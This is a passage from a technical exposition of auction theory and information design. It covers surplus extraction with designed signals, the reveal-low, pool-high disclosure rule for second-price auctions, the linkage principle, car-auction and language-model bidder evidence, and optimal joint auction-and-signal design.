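If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, L falls between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose that L is 0.7 and H is 0.9. The first bidder then wins and pays 0.7, which is 0.1 more than its value. But L can be 0.7 whenever the higher value, h, is between 0.4 and 1. The higher of two uniform values has density 2h, and L has density 2/h given h. The product doesn't depend on h, so when L is 0.7, h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1 and averages 0.7. In general, the winner's value averages L, as the No-Rent Winner principle requires.

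The signals are also independent. Summing over h gives L the density 8(1 − L), the same as the lower of two independent uniform draws from [1/2, 1]. Given L, H is uniform on [L, 1], as the higher draw would be. Each bidder's signal is therefore uniform on [1/2, 1] and gives no information about the rival's.

A bidder with signal 0.8 wins whenever the rival's signal is lower, and breaks even on average at every price. Outbidding a rival with signal 0.9 would mean paying 0.9 for an item worth 0.4 on average, because the bidder with the lower signal has the lower value. Bidding one's signal is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller collects the whole 2/3. Before the auction, a bidder with signal s estimates the value at only s − 1/4 (0.55 for a signal of 0.8), so everyone bids 0.25 more than they think the item is worth.

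The same approach works for any number of bidders and any symmetric prior, even if the bidders' values are correlated. The seller can always keep the signals within a short interval around the average highest value. With two uniform bidders, each receives a signal close to 2/3, and the small difference between the two signals determines who wins. If the highest value is the same in every possible case, the seller can get arbitrarily close to full extraction but not reach it.

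Independence alone therefore does not give bidders any rent. In the model where each signal depends only on the bidder's own value, bidders keep their rent because of that restriction on signals. Removing it makes the seller's task more demanding, since the signals must then depend on a comparison of all the bidders' values.

### How much rests on indifference

In Liu and colleagues' example, bidders earn zero whether or not they follow the scheme. A bidder can therefore bid 0 every time without losing anything, which would cut the seller's revenue from 2/3 to 0. If taking part cost anything, neither bidder would have a reason to participate.

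The same signals also support equilibria that bidders would prefer. Suppose each bidder bids c less than their own signal, where c is between 0 and 1/4.

1. A bidder who wins has the higher signal. The item is worth the rival's signal on average and costs c less than that, so every win gains c.
2. A bidder with signal s who outbids a rival with a higher signal s′ pays s′ − c for an item worth s/2. Since s is at least 1/2 and c at most 1/4, s/2 + c is at most s, which is less than s′. These wins lose money.

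Each c therefore gives an equilibrium. When c is 1/4, both bidders bid their estimates, revenue is 5/12 and the bidders keep 1/4. The seller wants the equilibrium with c equal to 0, which is the worst in the family for bidders and the only one in which they can bid less without reducing their payoff. Liu and colleagues prove that full extraction is possible in one equilibrium, but they do not prove that bidders would play it.

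Their second design removes the indifference by having a strict equilibrium, in which any other bid earns less. The signals lie in a short interval. When a bidder wins, the item is worth slightly less than the price if the price is in the lower half of the range between the lowest possible signal and the bidder's own, and slightly more if it is in the upper half. The gains outweigh the losses. Lowering the bid first gives up the wins at the highest prices, which are profitable, while raising it adds wins that lose money.

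This design lacks the ex post property, because a bidder who saw a low rival signal would rather lose. The incentives are also weak. With two bidders, an interval of length 0.1 and the corresponding adjustments, even the bidder with the best signal earns only about 0.0003 from following the scheme, or three cents on an item worth up to $100.

Strictness also protects only against deviations by a single bidder. For two uniform bidders, the signals in this version lie close to 2/3, and the loser's value averages about 1/3. If both bidders bid 0.2 less than their signals, the winner gains about 0.2, and a bidder who outbids a rival with a higher signal still loses money. This is also a strict equilibrium, and the bidders would have good reason to settle on it.

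### What independence denies the bidders

A mediator trying to help bidders could use correlated signals to give them the entire surplus. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it would tell the bidder with the higher value to bid 1 and the other to bid 0. The winner pays nothing, and the loser cannot profitably outbid a rival who bids 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that independent signals cannot give bidders the entire surplus in an efficient equilibrium if two bidders ever have different values. For bidders to get all of it, the second-highest bid must always be 0. If two bidders each bid a positive amount half the time, independence means that both do so a quarter of the time, and the seller earns something. So only one bidder can ever bid a positive amount, but then that bidder wins, or ties, even when someone else has a higher value.

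Bidders can get arbitrarily close to the whole surplus only if, in every possible case, either all the values are equal or at most one is positive. Suppose one of two bidders values the item at 1 and the other at 0. The mediator tells bidder 1 their own value and sends bidder 2 a random number just above 0. When bidder 1's value is 1, they win and pay almost nothing. When it is 0, they bid 0 and bidder 2 gets the item for free.

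Independence was not a problem in the first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and the mediator does not need to keep rival bids at zero.

Liu and colleagues show that in a second-price auction with two bidders with uniform values, independent signals can achieve any efficient split between full extraction and the full-information outcome, where the seller gets 1/3 and the bidders together get 1/3. The seller picks a threshold, and bidders with values above it learn their values exactly. Bidders below it receive signals in a narrow interval, designed to leave them no gain when both values are low. With a threshold of 1/2, that interval is close to 1/3, the average of the higher value when both are below 1/2. Revenue is 5/12, the same as with the best reserve price, but the item always sells, so the bidders keep 1/4 instead of 1/6.

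### Correlation that the seller does not choose

When bidders' information is already correlated, sellers can also extract surplus by changing the payments instead of the signals. An early example is Myerson's side-bets for two bidders who each value the item at 10 or 100. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) characterize exactly when this is possible, which depends on whether the seller can construct suitable lotteries.

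In Myerson's example, the two bidders' values are equal with probability 2/3. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction and adds a bet on the rival's report: each bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. A bidder with value 10 expects the rival to have value 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet costs them nothing on average. It costs a bidder with value 100 an average of 30, which equals the rent the auction would have left them. A bidder's own report does not affect the bet, so reporting truthfully is still a dominant strategy. The seller collects the full expected surplus of 70.

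Payments do all the work here, and they grow as the correlation weakens.

| Probability that the two values are equal | Payment if the rival reports 100 | Receipt if the rival reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 223 | 182 |
| 0.505 | 2,250 | 2,205 |

When the probability is 1/2, the bidders' values are independent. Both types of bidder then have the same beliefs about the rival, so any bet about the rival has the same expected cost for both. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny 1992) concludes from results of this kind that information rents are an artifact of assuming independence. It also gives the exact condition under which a seller can make those rents arbitrarily small.

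The table suggests instead that the unrealistic assumption is unlimited bets. Mares and Harstad cite a 1991 result by Robert that these mechanisms no longer extract the full surplus if bidders can pay only a limited amount or are even slightly risk-averse. The bets also rely on the participation constraint being interim. A bidder with value 10 who meets a rival with value 100 pays 60 and gets nothing, and *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is generally impossible when no bidder may lose money ex post.

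Designed signals avoid the bets, since losers never pay and a winner loses at most the price. But they require a mediator that can base signals on everyone's values, whereas Cremer and McLean's seller knows only how the values are distributed and asks bidders to report their own. Their seller also does not need bidders to be indifferent between bids, because honesty is a dominant strategy in the example above, although bidders are indifferent about taking part.

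Correlation of the required kind may also be uncommon. The bets distinguish bidders by what they believe about rivals, so they work only if bidders with different values also hold different beliefs. Two bidders with the same beliefs, one with value 10 and the other with value 100, would find every bet equally attractive, and the second would keep a rent. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the earlier claim that extraction is almost always possible depends on which set of priors the analyst considers. If the set contains every mixture of its members and includes at least one prior under which beliefs do not reveal values, full extraction is almost always impossible.

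## How much to tell bidders before a second-price auction

A seller who can base signals on a comparison of all the bidders may be able to capture the entire surplus. But many sellers can only tell each bidder something about that bidder's own value. Each bidder's dominant strategy is then to bid their estimate of it, and the seller only chooses how accurate to make the estimates. In 2022 Bergemann and colleagues solved this problem for a second-price auction with no reserve price. They assume that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, that bidders initially know only that distribution, and that all bidders receive signals under the same rule.

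### Better allocation, larger rents

The winner pays the second-highest of the bidders' value estimates. More accurate signals make it more likely that the item goes to the bidder who values it most, which increases total surplus. They also spread the estimates apart, and the winner's surplus is the gap between the top two.

With two bidders, the seller should reveal nothing. The price is the lower of their two estimates, so it is at most the average of the two. Each estimate equals the prior mean in expectation, so expected revenue is at most the prior mean, which is what the seller earns when neither bidder is informed. Revealing values can reduce revenue sharply. If each bidder independently values the item at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise, uninformed bidders both bid 1 and the price is 1. If they know their values, the price is 100 in one auction out of 10,000 and 0 in the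 rest, for an average of 0.01.

With many bidders, telling them nothing loses the revenue that competition between them would bring. If ten bidders have values uniform on [0,1], the winner pays 0.5 when they are uninformed and 0.818 on average when they are informed. With three such bidders, the borderline case, full disclosure and no disclosure both bring in 1/2 on average.

The seller can do better than telling bidders everything or nothing because rents are concentrated among bidders with high values. When three bidders know their values, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], a bidder with value v wins with probability v² and expects to gain v³/3. That is 0.24 for a value of 0.9 but only 0.003 for 0.2. Informing the low bidders costs the seller almost nothing, and keeping them out of the pool raises the value that everyone in it expects.

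### Reveal low values and pool high ones

The best rule sets a cutoff at some percentile of the value distribution. Bidders below the cutoff learn their exact value, and bidders above it learn only that they are above it. The cutoff percentile depends only on the number of bidders.

For three bidders it is the 25th percentile. If values are uniform on [0,1], a bidder with a value of at least 1/4 therefore estimates it at 5/8. The price depends on how many bidders are in the pool:

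- With probability 27/32, at least two are, and the price is 5/8.
- With probability 9/64, exactly one is. The price is then the higher of two values below 1/4, which averages 1/6.
- With probability 1/64, nobody is. The price is the middle of three values below 1/4, which averages 1/8.

Average revenue is 283/512, or about 0.553.

| Three bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus | Welfare |
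|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders learn nothing | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Bidders learn their value only if it is below 1/4 | 0.553 | 0.065 | 0.618 |
| Bidders learn their value | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Bidders learn their value only if it is above 1/2 | 0.469 | 0.266 | 0.734 |

The last row shows the rule that is best for the bidders, which pools low values instead of high ones. Full disclosure is best for a designer who values a dollar of bidders' surplus at between 50 cents and a dollar of revenue. A designer who puts less weight on bidders' surplus should pool high values, and one who puts more weight on it should pool low values.

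Hiding information can also raise more revenue than the classic method of setting a reserve price. If the three bidders know their values, the best reserve price is 1/2, which yields revenue of 0.531. Pooling without a reserve yields 0.553.

### Deriving the cutoff

In their 2026 framework, Bergemann and colleagues derive the cutoff by concavification, which means replacing a curve with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. Describe each bidder by a quantile t, the share of the value distribution that lies below that bidder's value. Let V(t) be the value at quantile t and W(t) the estimate there. Let A(t) be the probability that at least two of the N bidders have quantiles above t. Subtracting the cases where nobody or exactly one bidder is above t gives

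A(t) = 1 − N·t^(N−1) + (N − 1)·t^N.

1. The price exceeds the estimate at quantile t only if at least two bidders are above t. Each small increase dW in the estimate at t therefore adds A(t)·dW to average revenue. Revenue is W(0) plus the sum of these contributions.
2. Suppose the seller pools the quantiles from a to b, whose values average m. The estimate then jumps from V(a) to m at a, and from m to V(b) at b. These jumps contribute A(a)·(m − V(a)) + A(b)·(V(b) − m). Integration by parts gives the same total if bidders know their values but a straight line from A(a) to A(b) replaces the curve between a and b.
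3. Pooling therefore pays wherever that straight line lies above the curve. Let Ā be the concavified curve. Pooling wherever Ā is above A earns what fully informed bidders would pay if the curve were Ā.
4. No other information structure does better. Replacing A with Ā can only raise the revenue from any set of estimates. Revenue under Ā is the sum of the estimates weighted by the downward slope of Ā, and this weight never falls as t rises. The sum is therefore largest when the estimates are as spread out as possible, which means that they equal the values.
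5. The curve A is concave for t below (N − 2)/(N − 1) and convex above it. The concavified curve therefore follows A up to some point q and then runs straight to its end, where A(1) = 0. The straight part must touch A at q with the same slope, which requires A(q) = N(N − 1)·q^(N−2)·(1 − q)².

Dividing both sides by (1 − q)² leaves an equation that is easy to solve by hand for small N:

1 + 2q + 3q² + … + (N − 1)·q^(N−2) = N(N − 1)·q^(N−2).

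With three bidders, the equation for q is 1 + 2q = 6q, so q = 1/4. With four, it is 1 + 2q + 3q² = 12q², so q is about 0.46. With two bidders, A(t) = (1 − t)² is convex everywhere, so the straight line covers the whole range and the seller reveals nothing.

The values don't enter the calculation, because A depends only on the number of bidders. The 2022 paper by Bergemann and colleagues gives a more direct reason. Suppose the seller lowers the cutoff slightly. If the second-highest bidder's value v was just below the old cutoff, that bidder is now in the pool, and the price rises from v to the pool's average m. If the price was already m, it falls slightly, because the pool now includes lower values. The gain and the loss are both proportional to m − v, so when the seller sets them equal, m − v cancels and only the probabilities remain.

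| Bidders | Cutoff percentile | Average number of bidders in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 25th | 2.25 |
| 4 | 46th | 2.15 |
| 5 | 58th | 2.08 |
| 10 | 81st | 1.93 |
| Very many | approaches 100th | 1.79 |

The pool contains about two bidders on average, however many take part in the auction. Two are enough to make the price equal the pooled estimate, and a larger pool would sacrifice efficiency without adding much competition. The fraction of bidders pooled therefore depends on the number of bidders and not on the distribution of values, which is the reverse of Myerson's reserve price.

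The motivating application is online advertising. A publisher that follows the rule tells advertisers precisely when a viewer is a poor match for them, but puts all their good matches into one category. Economists use the term "conflation" for selling similar but distinct goods as if they were identical, and Levin and Milgrom suggested in 2010 that it could be useful in advertising markets.

### How far the rule extends

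Among rules that treat all bidders alike, this is the only optimal one. For two or three bidders, it also beats rules that tell different bidders different amounts, but nobody has proved this in general for larger auctions. The seller's gain depends heavily on the distribution of values, and remains substantial in very large auctions only if extremely high values are common enough.

With a fixed reserve price, the seller can also gain by pooling values near the reserve, and may still want to pool the highest values. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and the reserve is 0.30. If the seller tells bidders with values between 0.28 and 0.32 only that they are in that range, they all estimate their value at 0.30 and bid the reserve. A sale becomes more likely because bidders with values between 0.28 and 0.30 would otherwise have stayed out, but those with values between 0.30 and 0.32 bid slightly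 less than if they knew their exact values.

The reveal-low, pool-high shape also holds when the seller has several identical items, each bidder wants one, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The cutoff then depends on the number of items as well as the number of bidders.

### The linkage principle

The advice to hide high values appears to contradict Milgrom and Weber's (1982) linkage principle, the best-known result on disclosure in auctions. The principle holds that a seller raises expected revenue by committing to publish what it knows about the item. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2010) explain in *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes* that public information brings the bidders' assessments closer together, so they compete harder and the winner keeps a smaller rent.

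In the common-value first-price auction with one informed bidder, announcing the value removes that bidder's advantage and raises revenue from 1/3 to 1/2. In the problem that Bergemann and colleagues solved, by contrast, any informational advantage a bidder has comes from the seller.

| | Linkage principle | Reveal low, pool high |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the seller's information | All bidders, publicly | Each bidder privately |
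| What bidders know beforehand | Each has a private signal | Only the prior |
| How bidders' information is related | Affiliated: good news for one makes good news for the others more likely | Independent |
| Effect of more information on estimates | Brings them together | Spreads them apart |

Public announcements can also reduce revenue if bidders' tastes differ. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be a landscape or a portrait. One bidder values a landscape at 1 and a portrait at 0, and the other has the opposite values. If neither knows the subject, both bid 1/2. If the seller announces it, one bids 1 and the other 0, so welfare doubles but the price falls to 0. With four bidders, two of each taste, the announcement instead raises the price from 1/2 to 1. Board (2009) analysed this trade-off between efficiency and competition for private values in general.

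Tadelis and Zettelmeyer also note that the linkage principle does not always hold when a seller auctions several units at once, as Perry and Reny showed in 1999.

### Bidders who already know a range

Bidders often know something before the seller tells them anything. Sorokin extends the result to bidders who initially know only which of several ranges contains their value. The seller then applies a cutoff within each range, revealing values below it and pooling the rest.

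The derivation is the same, except that each straight line must now stay within one range. The point where A changes from concave to convex, (N − 2)/(N − 1), divides the ranges:

- Within a range that lies entirely below this point, the seller reveals everything.
- Within a range that lies entirely above it, the seller adds nothing.
- If a range contains this point, the seller may reveal its lower part and pool its upper part.

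With two bidders, the seller again adds nothing at all.

With three bidders, the dividing point is the median. If the range containing the median ends at quantile β, the cutoff is 3/4 − β/2 or the bottom of the range, whichever is higher. A bidder who knows nothing has a single range ending at 1, which gives the familiar cutoff of 1/4. If each bidder instead knows whether their value is in the top quarter of the distribution, the lower range ends at 3/4 and the cutoff rises to 3/8. Bidders in the bottom three-eighths of the distribution then learn their exact value. The next three-eighths learn only that they are in that group, and the top quarter learn nothing new.

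With uniform values, this earns the seller 0.509. The seller could have earned 0.553 if bidders didn't already know whether their values were in the top quarter, so that knowledge costs it 0.044. Telling bidders nothing more would earn only 0.453, because those in the lower range would all bid 3/8.

If bidders' initial knowledge takes any other form, the same kind of calculation gives only an upper limit on revenue.

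### Bidders who can check for themselves

Pooling works only while the pooled bidders remain uncertain of their values, and in Tian's model they can pay to check privately. Each bidder chooses the probability e of learning their exact value, at a cost that rises with e. The benefit of checking depends on rivals' bids, which depend on whether the rivals have checked. Tian proves that every disclosure rule nevertheless leads to exactly one symmetric equilibrium, provided that the marginal cost of increasing e keeps rising.

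Take three uniform bidders and a cost of e²/100, so that learning the value for certain costs 0.01. Under the original cutoff of 1/4, every pooled bidder checks. Even when all the others do so, a successful check is worth 0.029 to a pooled bidder, more than the marginal cost of 0.02 at e = 1. Everyone ends up fully informed and revenue is exactly 0.5, so the seller gains nothing by pooling. Tian's revenue formula also shows how the gain returns as checks become more expensive:

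| Cost of learning one's value for certain | Revenue with the 1/4 cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.529 |
| 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Checks impossible | 0.553 |

When a certain check costs 0.01, the best cutoff for a single pool rises to about 0.66. The pool is then narrow enough that bidders check with probability 0.67 instead of 1, and revenue is 0.5029. Revenue rises to 0.5035 if the seller reveals values below 0.44, puts those from 0.44 to 0.75 in one pool and puts those above 0.75 in another. Bidders in each pool then have less to learn and check slightly less than half the time. Tian proves that this two-pool rule beats every rule with a single pool at the top, though it may not be the best rule overall.

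The improvement from using two pools is less than 0.001. Cheap checks have a larger effect, eliminating about 95% of what the seller could gain by pooling.

Tian also considers values that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With two bidders, the original advice is to reveal nothing. If checks cost e²/200, revealing nothing brings in 0.2504 and full disclosure brings in 0.25. A signal that is correct 98% of the time brings in more, 0.2525.

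The results for three or more such bidders are weaker evidence against the original rule. Tian compares the alternatives only with revealing both values or pooling both, but a percentile cutoff can also split bidders who have the same value. With three bidders, the original rule reveals the lowest quarter of the distribution, which is half of the bidders with value 0, and pools everyone else at an estimate of 2/3. This is the same rule that Tian finds to be superior. With four bidders, Tian's rule reveals the lowest 46.7% and the original one the lowest 46.2%. With five or more, the original cutoff is above the median, so the pool contains only bidders with value 1 and the rule reveals everything, which Tian proves is optimal. The counterexamples that matter are therefore the three uniform bidders and the two bidders with values of 0 or 1.

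### Disclosure in car auctions

In *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*, Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015) tested the effect of disclosure in a field experiment with a company that auctions used cars to dealers in the United States. The company's technicians inspected cars and wrote standardized reports, with a condition grade from 1 (rough) to 5 (clean) and an estimated repair cost. The researchers randomly chose which reports the company posted online before the sale. According to their online appendix (2014), in weeks 21 to 29 the company posted reports for 2,528 dealer-owned cars and withheld them for 2,374.

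Under the linkage principle, posting reports should raise revenue on average but lower it for cars that turn out to be worse than buyers expected. The experiment supports only the first prediction. In their preliminary 2010 draft, Tadelis and Zettelmeyer found at least a weak increase in average revenue at every quality level, with the largest gains for cars in the very best and very worst condition. In the published paper, they likewise conclude that both good and bad news increased competition and revenue.

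Tadelis and Zettelmeyer attribute the gain from bad news to better matching between dealers and cars. Up to 12 auctions run at once, each lasting about 45 seconds, and dealers must choose which to attend. In the draft's example with two cars and four dealers, two dealers serve richer customers and value a clean car at $4,000 and a rough one at $1,000, while the other two value them at $3,000 and $2,000. If the dealers don't know which car is in which lane when they choose, they choose at random. The two cars then bring in $3,250 in total on average, partly because a lane with fewer than two bidders earns nothing. If the seller announces the grades, each pair goes to the car it values more than the other pair does, and the cars bring in $6,000.

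The theory of the cutoff assumes a fixed set of bidders, so it leaves out this benefit of disclosure. The experiment also cannot show whether a seller should pool high values, because the company posted either a full report to everyone or nothing.

Other evidence is consistent with the linkage principle. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer cite a 2008 study by De Silva and colleagues of highway contracts in Oklahoma, where average bids fell after the state began to publish its internal cost estimates. Contractors bid to do the work, so lower bids are better for the state.

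### Simulated bidders

The closest test of the reveal-low, pool-high rule uses language models in place of people. Yin (2025) built *InfoBid*, a simulation in which ten copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid in second-price auctions with values uniform on [0,1]. Yin varied what the bidders learned and ran 100 auctions for each setting. Under one rule, Yin pooled values above a threshold of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and pooled bidders learned either only that they were in the high tier or also the tier's average value.

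The models always bid their estimates when they knew their exact values or when the auctioneer withheld values at random. They often deviated when told only their tier. Bidders in a high tier tended to bid less than their stated estimates, and bidders in a low tier tended to bid more. Telling them the average value of their tier reduced both errors.

With the average included, revenue rose with the threshold, and pooling only the highest values earned the most. This fits the theory, which puts the best cutoff for ten bidders at about 0.81. But the theory also predicts that the benefit over full disclosure is small and that most of the thresholds in the simulation should do worse:

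| Ten bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|
| Pool above 0.2 | 0.600 |
| Pool above 0.4 | 0.699 |
| Pool above 0.6 | 0.788 |
| Pool above 0.8 | 0.825 |
| Full disclosure | 0.818 |

When pooled bidders heard only that they were in the high tier, they usually guessed a value of about 0.75, whatever the threshold. Yin did not tell them the disclosure rule, so they could not work out that their estimate should be 0.6 when the threshold was 0.2 and 0.9 when it was 0.8. The theory assumes that bidders know the rule, so a seller who keeps it secret would have to send them the average value for their tier.

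## Choosing the auction and the information together

The reveal-low, pool-high rule maximizes the seller's revenue in a second-price auction with no reserve price, but a seller who can also choose the auction rules earns more. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], choosing the auction rules and the signals together raises at least 0.625 in expected revenue, compared with 0.5 under the reveal-low, pool-high rule.

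As before, bidders initially know only the prior. Their values are independent, and each bidder's private signal is only about their own value. Bidders decide whether to take part after seeing their signals, and the seller cannot charge for the information.

### Myerson's auction with estimates

Once the seller has fixed the signals, Myerson's optimal auction applies with estimates in place of values. If a bidder has finitely many possible estimates, the virtual value of an estimate w is

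φ(w) = w − (w⁺ − w) · Pr(estimate above w) / Pr(estimate equal to w),

where w⁺ is the next higher estimate. The subtracted term is the rent that selling to w leaves to bidders with higher estimates. Nobody is above the highest estimate, so its virtual value is the estimate itself.

Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller informs bidder 1 fully and bidder 2 not at all. Bidder 1's virtual value is 2 when the value is 2, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the value is 1. Bidder 2's estimate and virtual value are both always 1.5. The item should therefore go to bidder 1 if bidder 1's value is 2, and otherwise to bidder 2. The seller can do this by offering the item to bidder 1 at a price of 2 and, if bidder 1 refuses, to bidder 2 at 1.5. Revenue is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. No design can earn more, because revenue cannot exceed the average of the higher of the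 two values, which is also 1.75.

The example comes from Cai and colleagues, who describe the values as lying "between 1 and 2". The numbers fit only if each value is exactly 1 or 2, because a bidder whose value could fall anywhere in that range would almost never pay 2.

### A product of two unknowns

In this example, the seller earns only 1.5 if it instead informs both bidders or neither. Finding the best combination of auction and information is hard because the value of each depends on the other.

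Let W(t) be a bidder's estimate at quantile t and X(t) the probability of winning there. Bergemann and colleagues write the expected revenue from one bidder as

X(0)·W(0) + ∫ (1 − t)·W(t) dX(t).

Every bidder buys the basic winning probability X(0) at the price W(0). Each further increment dX(t) sells at the price W(t) to the share 1 − t of bidders at or above quantile t. Revenue is linear in X when the signals are fixed, as in Myerson's problem, and linear in W when the auction rules are fixed, as in the disclosure problem. When the seller chooses both, the problem is bilinear because revenue depends on the product of the two.

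A bilinear problem need not be concave, so a design that no small change improves may still be far from the best. In the example with values of 1 or 2, informing only bidder 1 and informing only bidder 2 each earn 1.75. Halfway between these designs, each bidder receives a noisy signal that leads to an estimate of 1.25 or 1.75. If revenue were concave, the halfway design would also earn at least 1.75. But the virtual values for these estimates are 0.75 and 1.75, so the best auction earns only ¾ × 1.75 + ¼ × 0.75 = 1.5.

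When each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 − d or 1.5 + d, the best auction earns exactly 1.5 for every d from 0 (no information) to ½ (full information). A seller who used the same rule for both bidders and adjusted it in small steps would see no change in revenue and would never find the design that earns 1.75.

### Coarse partitions

Bergemann and Pesendorfer, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2007, found four properties of the optimal design:

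- The seller divides each bidder's range of values into intervals and tells the bidder only which interval contains the value. This is a monotone partition.
- The number of intervals is finite.
- The partitions differ between bidders, even if the bidders are identical beforehand.
- The seller can carry out the design by making take-it-or-leave-it offers to one bidder at a time.

The intervals arise because revenue is linear in the estimates when the rules are fixed, and a linear function over a convex set is highest at a corner. Bergemann and colleagues use a theorem by Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack that describes the corners. At each one, the range of values splits into intervals, and a bidder learns either the exact value or only the interval that contains it.

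Bergemann and colleagues also prove that a seller who chooses both the rules and the signals never reveals exact values over a whole interval. To see why, we can start with the two bidders with uniformly distributed values, both fully informed, in a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and change how the seller handles values between 0.8 and 0.9.

1. First, the seller treats all bidders in this range alike and picks one at random if there are two. The item sometimes goes to the lower virtual value. For a range of width h, this costs h³/6 per bidder, or about 0.00017 here.
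2. Next, the seller tells these bidders only that they are in the range, so their estimate is 0.85. They win with probability 0.85, against 0.80 for someone just below the range. The price of that extra 0.05 rises from 0.80 to 0.85, since no bidder in the range now knows that their value is only 0.80.
3. All bidders with values above 0.8 pay this increase, because the price of a high winning probability includes the price of each step below it. The gain is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005 per bidder.

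The gain is three times the cost. For a range of width 0.01 it would be thirty times the cost, because the gain shrinks with the square of the width and the cost with its cube. Pooling a narrow enough range therefore improves any design that reveals exact values over an interval. The same comparison is a reason not to divide values very finely.

The argument depends on narrow ranges of values, which do not exist if only a few values are possible. Bergemann and colleagues show that some pooling is still optimal with discrete values if the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, is at least that of eight equally likely values.

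### Why identical bidders get different information

Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The seller can tell bidder 1 only whether bidder 1's value exceeds 1/2, and offer the item at 0.75, which is bidder 1's expected value when it does. If bidder 1 refuses, the seller offers the item to bidder 2, who has learned nothing, at bidder 2's expected value of 0.5. Expected revenue is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625.

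Each price equals the buyer's estimate, so the seller collects all the value that its sales create. It should therefore sell to bidder 1 exactly when bidder 1's value exceeds 0.5, the amount it could otherwise collect from bidder 2. Nobody comes after bidder 2, so bidder 2 should buy regardless of their value and needs no information. The optimal information differs between the bidders only because of their places in the queue.

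| Two bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Both know their values, reserve 1/2 | 0.417 |
| Neither learns anything, price 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Both learn whether their value exceeds 1/3, price 2/3 | 0.593 |
| Bidder 1 learns whether their value exceeds 1/2, bidder 2 learns nothing, prices 0.75 then 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Highest possible welfare | 0.667 |

The third row shows the best the seller can do with the same cutoff and price for both bidders. If a third uniform bidder joins, the seller should approach that bidder first, with a cutoff of 0.625 and a price of 0.8125. Revenue rises to 0.695, compared with 0.553 for the best disclosure rule in a second-price auction with three bidders.

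The advantage of unequal treatment persists with more bidders. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with five bidders, where the value at quantile t is t⁴. In the best design that treats bidders alike, the seller tells each bidder only whether their value is above the 74th percentile, and sells to one of those above it for about 0.60. This earns 0.466, compared with 0.324 when bidders know their values and face the best reserve price. Approaching the five bidders in turn, with a different cutoff for each, earns 0.487.

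Offers work in general because there are finitely many signals. The seller can list every bidder's possible signals in order of virtual value and go down the list, making an offer to the bidder at each entry. If a bidder appears more than once, the first price must be low enough that the bidder does not prefer to wait for a later offer.

In the two-bidder design, bidders gain nothing on average. Bidder 1 loses money on half of their purchases, so the design would violate an ex post participation constraint.

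### Splitting a value between two signals

If values come in steps, the best interval may end partway through a step. A bidder with that value then sometimes gets the higher signal and sometimes the lower one. Cai and colleagues state that such random splitting is never necessary, but their own example of two buyers, each equally likely to value the item at 0, 1 or 2, shows that it can be. The revenue of 4/3 that they give as the highest possible is only the highest that partitions can achieve. The seller can do better as follows:

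- Buyer 1 learns if the value is 0. If the value is 2, a coin toss determines whether the seller says so or sends the message that it sends when the value is 1. After that shared message, the estimate is 4/3.
- Buyer 2 learns only whether the value is 0. If it is not, the estimate is 1.5.
- The seller offers the item to buyer 1 at 16/9, then to buyer 2 at 1.5, then to buyer 1 again at 4/3.

If buyer 1 knows that the value is 2, they gain 2/9 by accepting the first offer. If they wait, they gain 2/3 only if buyer 2 refuses, which has probability 1/3, so their expected gain from waiting is also 2/9. Expected revenue is 1/6 × 16/9 from the first offer, 5/6 × 2/3 × 3/2 from the second and 1/2 × 1/3 × 4/3 from the third. The total is about 1.352, which exceeds 4/3.

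The proof that splitting is unnecessary contains a sign error. It adds the change in revenue from moving a little of the split value into the lower signal to the change from moving the same amount out, and concludes that the sum is a gain. But moving some out lowers that signal's estimate by more than moving some in raises it, so this part of the sum is a loss. Bergemann and Pesendorfer's result is unaffected, because with continuous values no single value has a positive probability to split.

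### Two signals are enough for 63% of welfare

Cai and colleagues also give a simple design that always earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible welfare. This result does not rely on the faulty step. The seller calculates the probability qᵢ that bidder i has the highest value, and tells bidder i only whether their value is in the top share qᵢ of their distribution. The seller then offers the item to the bidders with good news, starting with the highest estimate bᵢ, at a price equal to each bidder's estimate.

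1. The highest possible welfare is the sum over bidders of qᵢ times bidder i's average value when it is the highest. That average is at most bᵢ, because bᵢ is the average of bidder i's best outcomes with total probability qᵢ. Welfare is therefore at most the sum of qᵢ·bᵢ.
2. If exactly one bidder always had good news, the seller would earn that whole sum.
3. The signals are independent, so sometimes several bidders have good news and sometimes none do. A known result about independent draws, called the correlation gap, shows that this costs the seller at most a fraction 1/e of the sum.

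With n identical bidders, each gets good news with probability 1/n, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This probability is 3/4 for two bidders and falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows. If two bidders have values distributed uniformly on [0, 1], each would face a price of 0.75, and expected revenue would be 0.5625, or 84% of the highest possible welfare.

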